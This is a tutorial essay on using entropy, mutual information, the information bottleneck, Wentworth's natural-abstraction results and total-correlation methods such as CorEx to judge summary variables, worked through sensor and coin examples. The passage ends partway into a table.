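# Mutual information as a measure of abstraction: what a summary variable captures, and how much of it

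## Entropy, mutual information and what a summary variable is

An abstraction is a description that leaves out most of a thing's detail but still answers some questions about it. The essay *Public Static* gives the example of a street map of New York, which omits potholes, water mains and building facades, though a walker can still use it to find the shortest route. Mathematically, we can represent the detailed thing as a large collection of random variables and the abstraction as one more variable, the summary variable, which carries only some of the information in the collection. Mutual information measures how much of that information the summary variable carries, in bits.

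Information theory began with telegraphs and telephones. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and ignored its meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. Ignoring meaning did engineers no harm, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the same quantities to identify a good abstraction.

### Entropy

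A random variable is a quantity with an uncertain value, together with a probability for each value it can take. All the variables here have finitely many values, so the formulas use simple sums.

Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of university lecture notes, asks how much information a person gains on learning that an event of probability p has happened, and lists the properties any sensible answer should have. The amount is never negative, and it is zero for a certain event and larger for rarer events. It changes only slightly when p changes slightly, and the amounts for two independent events add up. Only the logarithm of 1/p has all these properties. With base 2 the unit is the bit, so an event of probability 1/2 carries one bit, and two coins both landing heads (probability 1/4) carry two.

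The entropy of a random variable X is the average of this amount over the values of X:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict. A variable with eight equally likely values has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the maximum for eight values, and a variable with only one possible value has zero. Entropy is also the limit of lossless compression. By encoding many draws of X together, a good code can bring the average number of bits per draw as close to H(X) as one likes, but not below it.

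For two variables, the joint entropy H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after one observes X. The chain rule connects them:

H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X)

The joint entropy of X and Y is the entropy of X plus the uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known. If X and Y are independent, meaning that the probability of each pair of values is the product of the separate probabilities, knowing X does not reduce the uncertainty about Y, and the joint entropy is the sum of the two entropies. Any dependence makes the joint entropy smaller than that sum. English text shows how large the effect can be. If all 27 characters (the letters and the space) were equally likely, each would need about 4.75 bits, but Scarlett puts the real information content at about 1.34 bits per letter, since letters differ in frequency and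 earlier letters narrow down the next.

Shannon proved that, on average, knowing X never increases the uncertainty about Y, but a particular observation of X can increase it. Scarlett gives an example in which Y takes its rare value one time in a hundred, so its entropy is only about 0.08 bits. One particular value of X makes the two values of Y equally likely, which raises the uncertainty to one bit. Other values of X lower the uncertainty enough that the average does not rise.

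### Mutual information

The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which observing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

The last form shows that mutual information is symmetric, so X gives as much information about Y as Y gives about X. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, and it can never exceed the entropy of either variable. The mutual information between a variable and itself is its entropy, I(X;X) = H(X).

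A noisy copy falls in between. Let X be a fair bit and Y the same bit after it passes through a channel that flips it with probability δ. Then I(X;Y) = 1 − H₂(δ), where H₂(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. A channel that flips one bit in ten transmits about 0.53 bits, and one that flips half of them transmits nothing. A channel that flips every bit transmits the full bit, because the receiver can flip them all back. Mutual information depends only on the probabilities, so relabelling the values reversibly leaves it unchanged.

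Mutual information also captures dependence that a correlation coefficient misses. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is X squared. Their correlation is zero, even though X determines Y. Their mutual information is about 0.92 bits, which is all of Y's entropy.

Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for someone who already knows a third variable Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

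When the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Z is zero, X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, meaning that once Z is known, neither gives any further information about the other. Conditioning can raise or lower mutual information. The reading on one thermometer gives information about the reading on another in the same room, but it gives little to an observer who already knows the room's temperature. Two fair coin flips are independent, but someone who learns whether they matched can work out either flip from the other, so their conditional mutual information is one bit.

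There is a chain rule here too, and it prevents double counting:

I(X1,X2;Y) = I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y|X1)

The information that two variables together give about Y equals the information the first gives alone plus the information the second adds once the first is known.

One more result matters for summaries, the data processing inequality. Suppose someone computes Λ from X, with or without some added randomness, and uses nothing else about Y. Then

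I(Λ;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing X cannot add information about Y. The proof takes two applications of the chain rule. The pair (X,Λ) gives I(X;Y) bits about Y, because Λ adds nothing for someone who has X. Taken in the other order, the same pair gives I(Λ;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ). Both expressions count the same bits, so

I(X;Y) = I(Λ;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ)

and the last term cannot be negative. That term is the loss: the information about Y that was in X and did not make it into Λ. If it is zero, the summary is as good as the original for the purpose of predicting Y.

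*The Telephone Theorem*, an essay named after the children's game, applies the inequality repeatedly. Each player whispers what they heard to the next, so information about the first message can never increase along the chain. It also cannot fall below zero, so it approaches a limit as the chain gets longer. The information that survives is whatever nearly every player passes on almost perfectly, perhaps the message's length but not its words.

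### Summary variables

The parts X1, ..., Xn are the observed variables to be summarised, and X is all of them together. A summary variable Λ is a map from these many variables to a few. Usually the map is a plain function that sends many detailed states to the same value. For example, engineers count both 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts on a chip's wire as a logical zero.

Temperature is the everyday example of a summary variable. A box of gas holds an enormous number of particles, each with its own position and velocity, but *Public Static* points out that for an ideal gas near equilibrium, the temperature, the number of particles and the volume of the container are enough to predict the pressure very precisely. Topos Institute's talk slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, illustrate the contrast with long rows of decimals followed by the gas law, PV = nRT. Wentworth and Lorell (2025),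 in *Natural Latents*, note that any one moderately sized chunk of the gas yields a very precise estimate of the temperature, and that chunks far enough apart are roughly independent given the temperature. They call a summary with both properties a natural latent.

If Λ is a function of X, then H(Λ|X) = 0 and the general formula I(X;Λ) = H(Λ) − H(Λ|X) reduces to I(X;Λ) = H(Λ), so the summary's information about the parts equals its entropy. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) also allows maps that are partly random, and for these the information is less than the entropy. For example, a summary that records one fair bit of X and the result of an unrelated fair coin flip has two bits of entropy but only one bit of information about X.

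A statistician may also assume a summary variable that explains the parts but is not computed from them, such as the unknown bias of a die. The bias explains why the rolls resemble each other, though no finite number of rolls reveals it exactly. The definition of I(X;Λ) is the same whether Λ is computed or assumed.

### Three sensors

A small example makes it possible to work out all of these quantities by hand. Three sensors sit in one room. Each reads two facts about the room, S (say, whether the light is on) and T (whether the door is open). Each also picks up one bit of noise from its own electronics, N1, N2 or N3. All five bits are fair and independent of one another. The reading of sensor i is

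Xi = (S, T, Ni)

Each reading has three bits of entropy, H(Xi) = 3, so the separate entropies add up to 9. But S and T appear in all three readings, so only five of the nine bits are distinct. The three readings together therefore have 32 equally likely states, and H(X) = log₂ 32 = 5. The difference of 4 bits is the total correlation, which measures all the dependence among the readings.

Any two sensors have H(X1) + H(X2) − H(X1,X2) = 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 bits of mutual information, which are S and T. Conditioning on S leaves 1 bit, and conditioning on both S and T leaves none, because only independent noise remains. Reducing the second sensor's reading to S alone lowers the information it gives about the first from 2 bits to 1, consistent with the data processing inequality. The lost bit is I(X1;X2|S), which corresponds to T, the door.

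Let Λ be a summary of all three readings. Every summary in the table is a function of X, so its score I(X;Λ) equals its entropy.

| Summary Λ | What it holds | I(X;Λ) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | Nothing | 0 |
| S | One shared bit | 1 |
| N1 | The noise of one sensor | 1 |
| (S, T) | Both shared bits | 2 |
| (N1, N2, N3) | All the noise | 3 |
| X | A full copy of the readings | 5 |

Anyone asked to summarise the sensors would presumably report the light and the door, but that summary, (S, T), ranks third on the scale. The full copy ranks first, even though it drops nothing and so is hardly an abstraction. A copy gets the highest possible score for any X, because I(X;Λ) can never exceed H(X) and a copy always reaches that limit.

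Penalizing the summary's entropy does not make (S, T) the unique best summary, whatever the size of the penalty. Suppose we choose the Λ that maximizes I(X;Λ) − c·H(Λ), where c is the penalty per bit. If Λ is a function of X, then I(X;Λ) = H(Λ), so the score is (1 − c)·H(Λ). The full copy therefore scores highest again when c is below 1, and the constant scores highest when c is above 1. When c is exactly 1, every function of X scores zero. Random summaries do no better in any of these cases.

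A strict budget fails for a different reason. If the summary is allowed exactly one bit, S and N1 tie, although S is a fact about the room and N1 is static in a single device. Any rule that sorts the 32 states into two groups of 16 also scores exactly one bit. There are about 300 million such rules, and nearly all of them are meaningless mixtures of light, door and noise. With a budget of two bits, (S, T) ties with every other pair of the five variables, including (N1, N2) and (S, N3).

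The ties arise because the theory quantifies information "without any regard to significance or importance", as Scarlett's notes put it. I(X;Λ) treats the three readings as a single variable with 32 equally likely states, so the result is unaffected by S appearing in all three readings and N1 in only one. To prefer S, one has to add a purpose for the summary or make some use of the division of X into parts.

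*Public Static* defines an abstraction by its purpose, as a model that throws information away and still answers some set of queries correctly. The essay observes that any model meets this definition if the queries can be chosen afterwards to suit it. For example, N1 is a perfect abstraction of the room for a person whose only query is about the noise in the first sensor. The essay and its companion piece, *Why is abstraction useful?*, propose keeping whatever is relevant to variables "far away" from the part in question, which at least fixes the queries in advance.

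Tishby and colleagues had found the same difficulty with speech. A transcript keeps every word and has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, but it may be nearly useless to a listener who wants to know who is speaking. They concluded that extracting a relevant summary of data is not a well-posed problem until someone defines relevance. For the three sensors, that means saying which of the five bits should count and why.

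## Summaries judged by what they say about something else

Suppose we value a summary Λ only for the information it gives about a chosen target variable Y. Its score is then I(Λ;Y), and I(X;Λ), its information about the parts, counts against it. This breaks the tie between S and N1 in the three-sensor example. If we want to know whether the light is on, Y is S itself, so the summary S scores one bit and N1 scores zero.

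### Sufficient statistics

A summary Λ computed from X is a sufficient statistic for Y if it keeps all the information that X has about Y:

I(Λ;Y) = I(X;Y)

A summary Λ of X may carry less information about Y than X does. The difference is I(X;Y|Λ), the loss term from the data processing inequality. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Λ. A forecaster who sees only Λ then assigns the same probabilities to the values of Y as one who sees all of X.

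A full copy of X is sufficient for every target, so sufficiency does not guarantee a short summary. A minimal sufficient statistic is a function of every other sufficient statistic. Grouping all the states of X that lead to the same probabilities for Y, and recording only the group, gives such a statistic. Merging two groups would lose information about Y because their states lead to different probabilities, and splitting a group would add detail that does not help predict Y.

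A coin has a bias, or probability of landing heads, that is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Someone tosses it three times to find out which. X is the sequence of tosses and Y is the bias, which has one bit of entropy.

| Summary Λ | I(X;Λ) in bits | I(Λ;Y) in bits | Shortfall I(X;Y\|Λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0.594 |
| The first toss | 1.000 | 0.278 | 0.316 |
| The majority | 1.000 | 0.518 | 0.075 |
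| The count of heads | 1.999 | 0.594 | 0 |
| All three tosses in order | 2.760 | 0.594 | 0 |

The first toss is a noisy copy of the bias that is wrong one time in five, so it gives 1 − H₂(0.2) = 0.278 bits of information about the bias. The majority is wrong only when at least two tosses go against the bias, which has probability 0.104, so it gives 1 − H₂(0.104) = 0.518 bits. The two summaries have the same entropy, but the majority gives nearly twice as much information about the bias.

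The count of heads captures all the information the tosses contain about the coin's bias. The order of the tosses is irrelevant, because heads-heads-tails is as likely as tails-heads-heads whichever bias the coin has. The count is also minimal, since each of its four values leads to a different forecast. The probability that the bias is 0.8 is about 98.5% after three heads and 80% after two. The majority captures less information because it merges these two cases.

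The majority captures 87% of the available information with half the bits that the count needs, but it is not a sufficient statistic, because a sufficient statistic must lose none of that information. This requirement is a serious limitation for most data. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, motivates the next method by saying that most distributions lack exact minimal sufficient statistics. That is too strong for variables with finitely many values, because grouping states by their forecasts always produces one. But in messy data hardly any two states lead to exactly the same forecast, so the groups are tiny and the minimal sufficient statistic is almost as large as X.

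### The information bottleneck

Tishby and colleagues started from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. It finds the fewest bits that keep the average error of a reconstruction below a given limit. Somebody must first supply a distortion function, which sets how bad each possible error is. Tishby and colleagues objected that an arbitrary choice of this function is an arbitrary choice of which features matter. For speech, nobody knows the right function. In many problems, however, a second variable already shows what matters, such as a transcript for speech recognition or the speaker's name for speaker identification. They therefore proposed to look for the summary that minimises

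I(X;Λ) − β·I(Λ;Y)

They called this the information bottleneck, because the information that X has about Y has to pass through the small variable Λ. (Many later papers write T for the summary.) The number β sets the trade-off between a shorter description and more information about the target. With β = 5, adding up to five bits of description is justified if it gains one bit about the target.

The best summary is a constant from β = 0 to at least β = 1, because a summary of X can never have more information about Y than it has about X. As β grows without limit, the best summary approaches a minimal sufficient statistic. For the coin, among the five summaries in the table, the constant is best when β is below about 1.9, the majority is best between about 1.9 and 13.2, and the count is best above that. The full sequence is never best, because it keeps more information about the flips than the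 count does but adds nothing about the bias. The entropy penalty tried on the three sensors had no such middle range, and the best summary changed directly from the full copy to the constant.

The most information about Y that any summary can give, plotted against the bits it keeps about X, forms a curve that rises from zero and levels off at I(X;Y). Its slope at each point is 1/β. In the coin example, the majority takes one bit to describe and gives 0.518 bits about the bias. Going from the majority to the count takes a second bit and adds only 0.075 bits about the bias. Recording the order of the tosses takes a further 0.76 bits and adds nothing. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) treats the horizontal axis as a limited capacity for encoding a signal, so that the method determines which features of the signal to store first. Tishby and colleagues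 state explicitly that no single point on the curve is the right one.

The best summary at a given β has an exact form. Let D(x,λ) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the forecast P(Y|x) to the forecast P(Y|λ). This is the average number of extra bits that a person pays for encoding Y with the second forecast when the first is correct. Then

p(λ|x) = p(λ)·exp(−β·D(x,λ)) / Z(x,β)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one (and D here uses natural logarithms). A state x is most likely to go to a summary value whose forecast for Y resembles its own. The distortion function that rate-distortion theory needed as an input thus comes out as a result, once someone has chosen Y.

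The equation is circular, because P(Y|λ) depends on the assignments p(λ|x) that it is supposed to determine. Tishby and colleagues solve it by iteration:

1. Start with any assignment of states to summary values.
2. Work out how common each summary value is, and what forecast for Y it leads to.
3. Use the formula to reassign the states, then repeat from step 2 until nothing changes.

Suppose Λ may take two values, β is 2, and the iteration starts from the majority of the three tosses. It converges to a noisy version of the majority, which is "heads" 96% of the time after three heads but only 88% of the time after two. This summary carries 0.63 bits about the tosses and 0.38 bits about the bias, a better trade-off at β = 2 than the exact majority. When β is below about 1.5, the same iteration converges to a summary that is independent of the tosses. Tishby and colleagues describe such thresholds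 as phase transitions, where more detailed summaries branch off from simpler ones as β rises.

The iteration provably converges, but different starting points can lead to different summaries. The user also has to decide how many values Λ may take.

The review *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) remarks that intuition seems to have motivated the use of mutual information to measure relevance, and that a link to a well-posed coding problem came only later, through logarithmic loss. Under this loss, a forecaster states a probability for each value of Y and incurs a loss of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability they gave to the value that occurs. The lowest average loss for a forecaster who sees Λ is H(Y|Λ), so raising I(Λ;Y) lowers the average loss of the best possible forecaster. For the coin, that loss is 1 bit without any data, 0.48 bits with the majority and 0.41 bits with the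 count. Logarithmic loss does not fit the needs of someone who cares more about some errors than others, and for that person the bottleneck may keep the wrong information.

*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists neuroscience, speech recognition and deep learning among the fields that have used the method, though researchers dispute whether it explains deep learning. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, connect the method to causal states, which group the histories of a process by what they predict about its future.

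### Information at a distance

The bottleneck leaves the choice of Y to the user. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher who wrote *Public Static* and *The Telephone Theorem*, proposes everything far away as a target meant to suit many users. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of his work, illustrates the idea with a mouse fleeing from a cat. The movement of each hair on the cat has no effect on the mouse that the mouse could predict, because noise washes it out. The cat's position and direction of movement do matter to the mouse, and would matter to most other animals in the area.

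Wentworth's formal definition is in an essay that shares its title with the Topos Institute slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. For each variable Xi, someone specifies which other variables are nearby, and all the rest are far. A summary f(Xi) is acceptable if

P(far variables | Xi) = P(far variables | f(Xi))

In other words, f(Xi) is a sufficient statistic of Xi for the far variables. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can replace a distant star with its total mass and centre of mass, because the arrangement of matter inside the star makes practically no difference at that range. In the three-sensor example, if sensors 2 and 3 count as far from sensor 1, the minimal summary of sensor 1 is (S, T), which includes both the light and the door but not the noise. Entropy alone could not single out this summary.

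The essay's definition averages over nearby variables, which can lose information. Suppose two neighbouring coins are fair and independent, and a distant lamp lights up when they match. Once we average over its neighbour, each coin gives no information about the lamp, so the definition allows both summaries to be empty, even though the two coins together determine whether the lamp is lit. Treating the pair as a single variable fixes this, but then the result depends on how we group the variables.

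Wentworth also gives a causal version for planning. Someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can work out the Los Angeles streets later if all Bay Area routes that reach the same highway at the same time have the same consequences from there on. This must hold for any action the driver might take, so matching observed probabilities is not enough.

### The Telephone Theorem

*The Telephone Theorem* is about what form the surviving information takes. Let M0 be the original message and M1, M2 and so on the later ones. They form a Markov chain, so each message depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. In a physical system, the messages are layers. Information about a toaster's temperature must cross each layer of air between the toaster and a thermometer across the kitchen to reach the thermometer. Each layer only has to be a Markov blanket, a set of variables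 that, once known, makes everything inside it independent of everything outside.

As in the children's game, the information about M0 falls toward a limit along the chain. The rest of the argument is about what happens after it stops falling.

1. Mn+1 is a processed version of Mn, so the information lost at one step is the shortfall I(M0;Mn|Mn+1).
2. If this is zero, a person who has Mn+1 learns nothing more about M0 from Mn. By the Markov property, a person who has Mn learns nothing more from Mn+1 either.
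3. So for every pair of values m and m′ that can occur together, P(M0|Mn = m) = P(M0|Mn+1 = m′). Both messages lead to the same forecast for the original.
4. Define fn(Mn) as that forecast. Then fn(Mn) = fn+1(Mn+1) with probability 1, and fn(Mn) carries all the information that Mn has about M0.

Wentworth calls the equality in step 4 a deterministic constraint. For variables with finitely many values, *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* also proves the converse, so one step loses no information about M0 if and only if such a constraint carries all of it.

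If a message consists of two fair bits, and each player copies the first exactly but flips the second with probability 0.1, the second message has 1.53 bits of information about the original and the third has 1.32. After ten steps, only about 1.008 bits remain. The limit is one bit, which is preserved by the constraint that successive messages have the same first bit.

For a box of gas, the layers can be snapshots of all the molecules at successive times. Chaotic collisions scramble the molecules' positions and velocities, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. These three quantities are the familiar macroscopic variables, and the theorem gives a reason for choosing them.

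Wentworth summarised the result by saying that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run. Chan, Lang and Jenner consider the theorem much narrower, because it is about the limit, and at any finite step the constraint may fail to hold exactly. In an example from Wentworth's essay, someone cuts two strings to match the length of an original, each with an independent random error of standard deviation σ, and throws the original away. They then cut two new strings to match each of those, and so on. No string exactly matches its parent, and the average length of one layer never exactly equals the average of the next. But each layer has twice as many strings as the one before, so the averages change less and less. In the limit, the average is as good as a single measurement of the original with an error of standard deviation σ.

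If the original lengths follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 3σ, the first layer contains 2.12 bits of information about them and the second contains 1.85. The amount levels off at 1.66 bits in later layers, although no exact constraint ever carries the information that remains.

The theorem also sets no limit on how much of the message survives. If every player copies the whole message perfectly, all the conditions hold and the "summary" is the complete message. Wentworth wrote in a later essay that the existence of small summaries for most physical systems was basically proven, though the mathematics had not yet dealt with their size. Chan, Lang and Jenner reject that description because a claim that small summaries exist is a claim about size. They agree that our universe has good small summaries at large distances, but the evidence for this comes from examples and intuition,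 and the theorem adds little to it.

Lang raised a further objection in a comment on *The Telephone Theorem*. The theorem keeps the original M0 fixed and describes how distant messages summarise it. An abstraction of the toaster would instead have to summarise the toaster, keeping what is relevant to distant things. The strings show that these two kinds of summary can differ. Any change in the original length, even in the last decimal, slightly changes the probabilities for the distant layers. A sufficient statistic of the original must therefore keep every decimal, even though fewer than two bits reach those layers. A bottleneck with a moderate β would keep only a rough length.

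### What survives resampling

In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the research podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Wentworth about a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth answered that layers drawn along one beam give a different abstraction from layers drawn along the other. He also said that the theorem has no measure of distance, only a sequence of nested layers, which may be closely or loosely packed.

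His 2022 essay *Abstractions as Redundant Information* removes the layers from the definition. The new definition starts with the values of all the parts and changes them one at a time. Each step replaces the value of a randomly chosen part with a new one, drawn from that part's probability distribution given the current values of all the others. The redundant information is the mutual information between the original values and the values after many steps.

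In the three-sensor example, when the procedure picks sensor 1, it discards that sensor's reading and draws a new one given sensors 2 and 3. The light and the door stay the same, because the other two readings still contain them, but the noise bit N1 is replaced by a fresh coin flip. Once the procedure has picked every sensor, the original noise is gone and only S and T remain, which are 2 of the original 5 bits. This doesn't require naming a target or specifying which sensors are far apart.

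Wentworth's simplest example is a coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, the coin and the record can be redrawn from each other forever without losing the result. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each redraw can introduce an error, and after a hundred redraws almost no information about the original toss remains.

With a finite number of parts, the procedure eventually loses all information if every combination of values is possible, however unlikely. Any small error rate therefore has this effect in the long run. Three sensors that each misread the light once in a million times would have no redundant information in the strict limit.

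Wentworth solves this by letting the number of parts go to infinity. Suppose n people each measure the length of a stick with error σ, and each round redraws first the length and then all the measurements. After t rounds, the length has typically drifted by σ√(2t/n). With 10,000 measurements, the drift is 0.14σ after a hundred rounds but 14σ after a million. Whether the length counts as redundant information therefore depends on whether the number of rounds or the number of measurements grows faster. Wentworth leaves this choice of limits to later mathematicians. In practice, he looks for information that takes a long time to disappear, which makes redundancy a matter of degree.

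The essay's main theorem concerns systems in which each part interacts directly only with its neighbours. Wentworth argues that parts far apart are independent given everything that resampling preserves, whichever nested layers one uses to define "far". The reason is that information can travel through many layers only if one can compute it from each layer separately. When resampling redraws a part in one layer, the other layers still hold that information and restore it. Wentworth aimed for what he called physics-level rigour and expected the proofs to contain subtle errors. Chan, Lang and Jenner proved a precise version of the Telephone Theorem, but they did not formalise this result and were not sure that a proof exists.

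### Choosing the target, the distance and the parts

Tishby and colleagues leave the choice of Y to the user. Their method takes the joint distribution of X and Y as given, and they say that the choice of Y determines which features count. The relevant target for a word might be its part of speech in grammar checking and its dictionary sense in information retrieval. Choosing a target this way is reasonable for an engineer with a task, but it does not show that a summary is a good abstraction in general, because one can always pick a target to suit the summary, as with the queries in *Public Static*.

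Wentworth's proposal narrows the choice but does not eliminate it, since "nearby" may vary by application. Greater distance also does not always give a better abstraction. Chan, Lang and Jenner use the example of a spinning gear, whose speed matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in noise in another galaxy. They think most interesting abstractions belong to such intermediate ranges, where the limit theorems do not apply. The second bit of the two-bit message above is worth 0.32 bits to a listener two steps away and nothing in the limit. The theorem cannot be used to decide whether that listener should keep track of it.

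Resampling avoids the question of distance, but someone still has to supply a probability distribution. One commenter on *Abstractions as Redundant Information* argued that the physical world probably contains no actual randomness, so the distribution must describe an observer's knowledge, and different observers would get different abstractions. Wentworth told another commenter that his mathematics uses a "God's eye" model, and that he planned to work out later what an observer inside the world could measure.

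The procedure also depends on how one divides the system into parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that copying variables, or merging several into one, can change which information is redundant. If a logbook holds an exact copy of the noise N1, that noise survives resampling just as the light does. Resampling several parts at a time handles this case, because it erases information that only a few parts hold.

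A change of coordinates is harder to deal with. In their example, two particles are always on the same side of a line, so each particle's position gives information about the other's. Physicists can just as well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in that description the redundancy disappears. The same is true of the unreliable record. The coin and the record share 0.53 bits, but we could instead write down how the coin landed and whether the record is wrong. These two variables determine the same facts but are independent, so resampling them erases everything.

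Wentworth has a partial answer, at least for physical systems. He told AXRP that things interact directly only with what is close to them in space and time, which suggests treating small regions of spacetime as the parts. This argument is weaker for a collection of documents or a table of survey answers, where the parts are whatever the person who gathered the data chose to record.

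## Summaries judged by what they say about each part

We can use the parts of X to judge a summary, rather than choosing a target from outside. If the parts vary together, they have something in common, and a good summary should account for it. This method also requires no measure of distance, but someone still has to divide X into parts.

### Total correlation

The total correlation of the three sensors was 4 bits. Satosi Watanabe introduced this measure in 1960, and for any number of parts it is

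TC(X) = H(X1) + ... + H(Xn) − H(X)

Total correlation is the number of extra bits needed to encode the parts separately instead of together. It is zero exactly when the parts are mutually independent, and for two parts it equals their mutual information. Despite its name, it covers every kind of dependence, not only linear dependence.

The conditional version, TC(X|Λ), uses the same formula with every entropy conditioned on Λ. It measures the dependence among the parts that remains for someone who knows the summary. The drop from TC(X) to TC(X|Λ) is therefore the dependence that Λ explains. Subtracting one formula from the other, term by term, gives

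TC(X) − TC(X|Λ) = Σ [H(Xi) − H(Xi|Λ)] − [H(X) − H(X|Λ)] = Σ I(Xi;Λ) − I(X;Λ)

where Σ adds up over the parts. A bit in the summary costs one bit through the last term and earns one bit for every part that contains it. A bit that appears in only one part breaks even, and a bit that appears in three parts has a net gain of two.

For the three sensors, the summary S explains 3 − 1 = 2 of the 4 bits, and (S, T) explains all 4 (6 − 2). N1 explains 1 − 1 = 0. Of the roughly 300 million rules that split the 32 states into equal halves, only three explain as much as 2 bits. These split the states by whether the light is on, whether the door is open, and whether S equals T.

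Including noise in the summary does not lower this score, however. The full copy of the readings explains 9 − 5 = 4 bits, the same as (S, T), because each extra noise bit adds equally to both terms of the subtraction. A limit on the size of the summary is therefore still needed to single out (S, T). If Λ may take at most four values, (S, T) is the only summary that explains everything, apart from relabelled versions of it.

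### Correlation Explanation

Ver Steeg and Galstyan built a learning method called CorEx on this score in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (2014). In the simplest case, CorEx looks for the Λ with at most k values that explains the most total correlation. *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation* (2017) describes this as a special, unsupervised version of the information bottleneck. Both methods penalize I(X;Λ), but CorEx uses the individual parts in place of the bottleneck's outside target.

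Real data usually have several sources of dependence, so CorEx can learn several summaries at once. It sorts the parts into groups, gives each group its own summary, and maximises the sum of the correlations that the summaries explain. In the original version each part belongs to only one group, so the sum never exceeds TC(X).

For a single group, the best summary has the form

p(λ|x) = p(λ) · Π [p(λ|xi) / p(λ)] / Z(x)

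where Π multiplies over the parts and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. We start from how common the value λ is overall. Each part then multiplies this by the factor by which its own reading raises or lowers the probability of λ. A hundred binary parts have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states, but the formula needs only the separate relation of each part to Λ, which a modest sample is enough to estimate.

As with the bottleneck, the formula is circular, because p(λ|xi) depends on the assignment it helps to determine. CorEx solves it by iteration:

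1. Give every sample random probabilities for the values of each summary, and connect every part to every summary with a random weight.
2. Estimate from the samples how common each summary value is and how it depends on each part.
3. Calculate the mutual information between each part and each summary, and shift each part's weight toward the summary it shares most information with.
4. Use the formula, with each part's factor raised to the power of its weight, to update the probabilities. Repeat from step 2 until the changes are negligible.

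The running time grows only linearly with the number of parts. The method may stop at a local optimum, so different random starts can give different summaries.

Once CorEx has learned a layer of summaries, it can treat them as parts and explain the correlations among them with a second layer, and so on. In a companion paper, *Maximally Informative Hierarchical Representations of High-Dimensional Data* (2014), Ver Steeg and Galstyan prove that the contributions of the layers add up to a lower bound on TC(X). A user can stop adding layers when a new one contributes almost nothing. In one test, they generated four hidden bits and 100 noisy measurements of each. With only 100 samples of all 400 measurements, the bound came within one per cent of the true total correlation after three iterations. In this paper, groups can also overlap. When applied to the monthly returns of 388 companies, CorEx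 linked the retailer Target to both a group of department stores and a group of home improvement shops.

Their best-known result uses a personality test. About ten thousand people rated how strongly they agreed with fifty short statements about themselves, such as that they were the life of the party. The test's designers had written each statement to measure one of the "big five" personality traits. CorEx sorted the statements into five groups that matched the designers' groups exactly, without being given the number of groups. Ver Steeg and Galstyan gave several standard clustering methods the correct number, and none recovered the groups perfectly. This is good evidence that CorEx finds the dependence in a questionnaire, but weaker evidence that people have five traits, since the designers chose statements that would cluster this way.

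In another experiment, Ver Steeg and Galstyan ran CorEx on 18,846 posts from twenty online newsgroups and obtained 326 first-layer summaries. Many corresponded to topics, such as cryptography or the sale of comic books. But three matched individual authors perfectly, because those authors ended their posts with long quotations that the preprocessing had failed to remove. The words of a fixed quotation always occur together, so one bit explains a great deal of correlation. Ver Steeg and Galstyan describe the patterns that CorEx finds as "low-hanging fruit". The three author summaries ranked among the top 20 by a normalised version of the score, although few readers of the newsgroups would have considered the quotations important.

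Others have since adapted the method. *Anchored Correlation Explanation* (2016) uses it to find topics in documents, and recommends running it from several random starts and keeping the result that explains the most total correlation. *Comprehensive discovery of subsample gene expression components by information explanation* applies it to cancer, where each summary groups genes that vary together and sorts patients into three levels of expression. *Latent Factor Models Meets Instructions* (2025) uses a linear version to group properties that have descriptions in ordinary language, so that a person can understand what each summary means. *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* (2026) uses only the conditional total correlation, to test a summary that a neural network has learned of a physical system. If the system's variables still depend on one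 another given the summary, the remaining bits measure what the network missed.

### Maximising the sum of mutual informations

CorEx subtracts I(X;Λ) from the sum of the mutual informations, Σ I(Xi;Λ). In the essay *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, Daniel C. proposes a simpler rule: fix the entropy of Λ and maximise the sum alone. Daniel C. claims that this minimises both errors that keep a summary from being a natural latent. The mediation error is TC(X|Λ), the dependence left among the parts given the summary. The redundancy error of a part is H(Λ|Xi), the uncertainty about the summary left after seeing only that part.

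The argument is short when Λ is a function of X. In that case I(X;Λ) = H(Λ), and the identity for explained correlation rearranges to

mediation error = TC(X) + H(Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ)

Each redundancy error is H(Λ) − I(Xi;Λ), so over n parts

sum of redundancy errors = n·H(Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ)

The data fix TC(X) and n. Once we also fix H(Λ), both errors are a constant minus the same sum, and every extra bit in the sum lowers each of them by one bit. The sensors illustrate this:

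| Summary Λ | H(Λ) | Σ I(Xi;Λ) | Mediation error | Sum of redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
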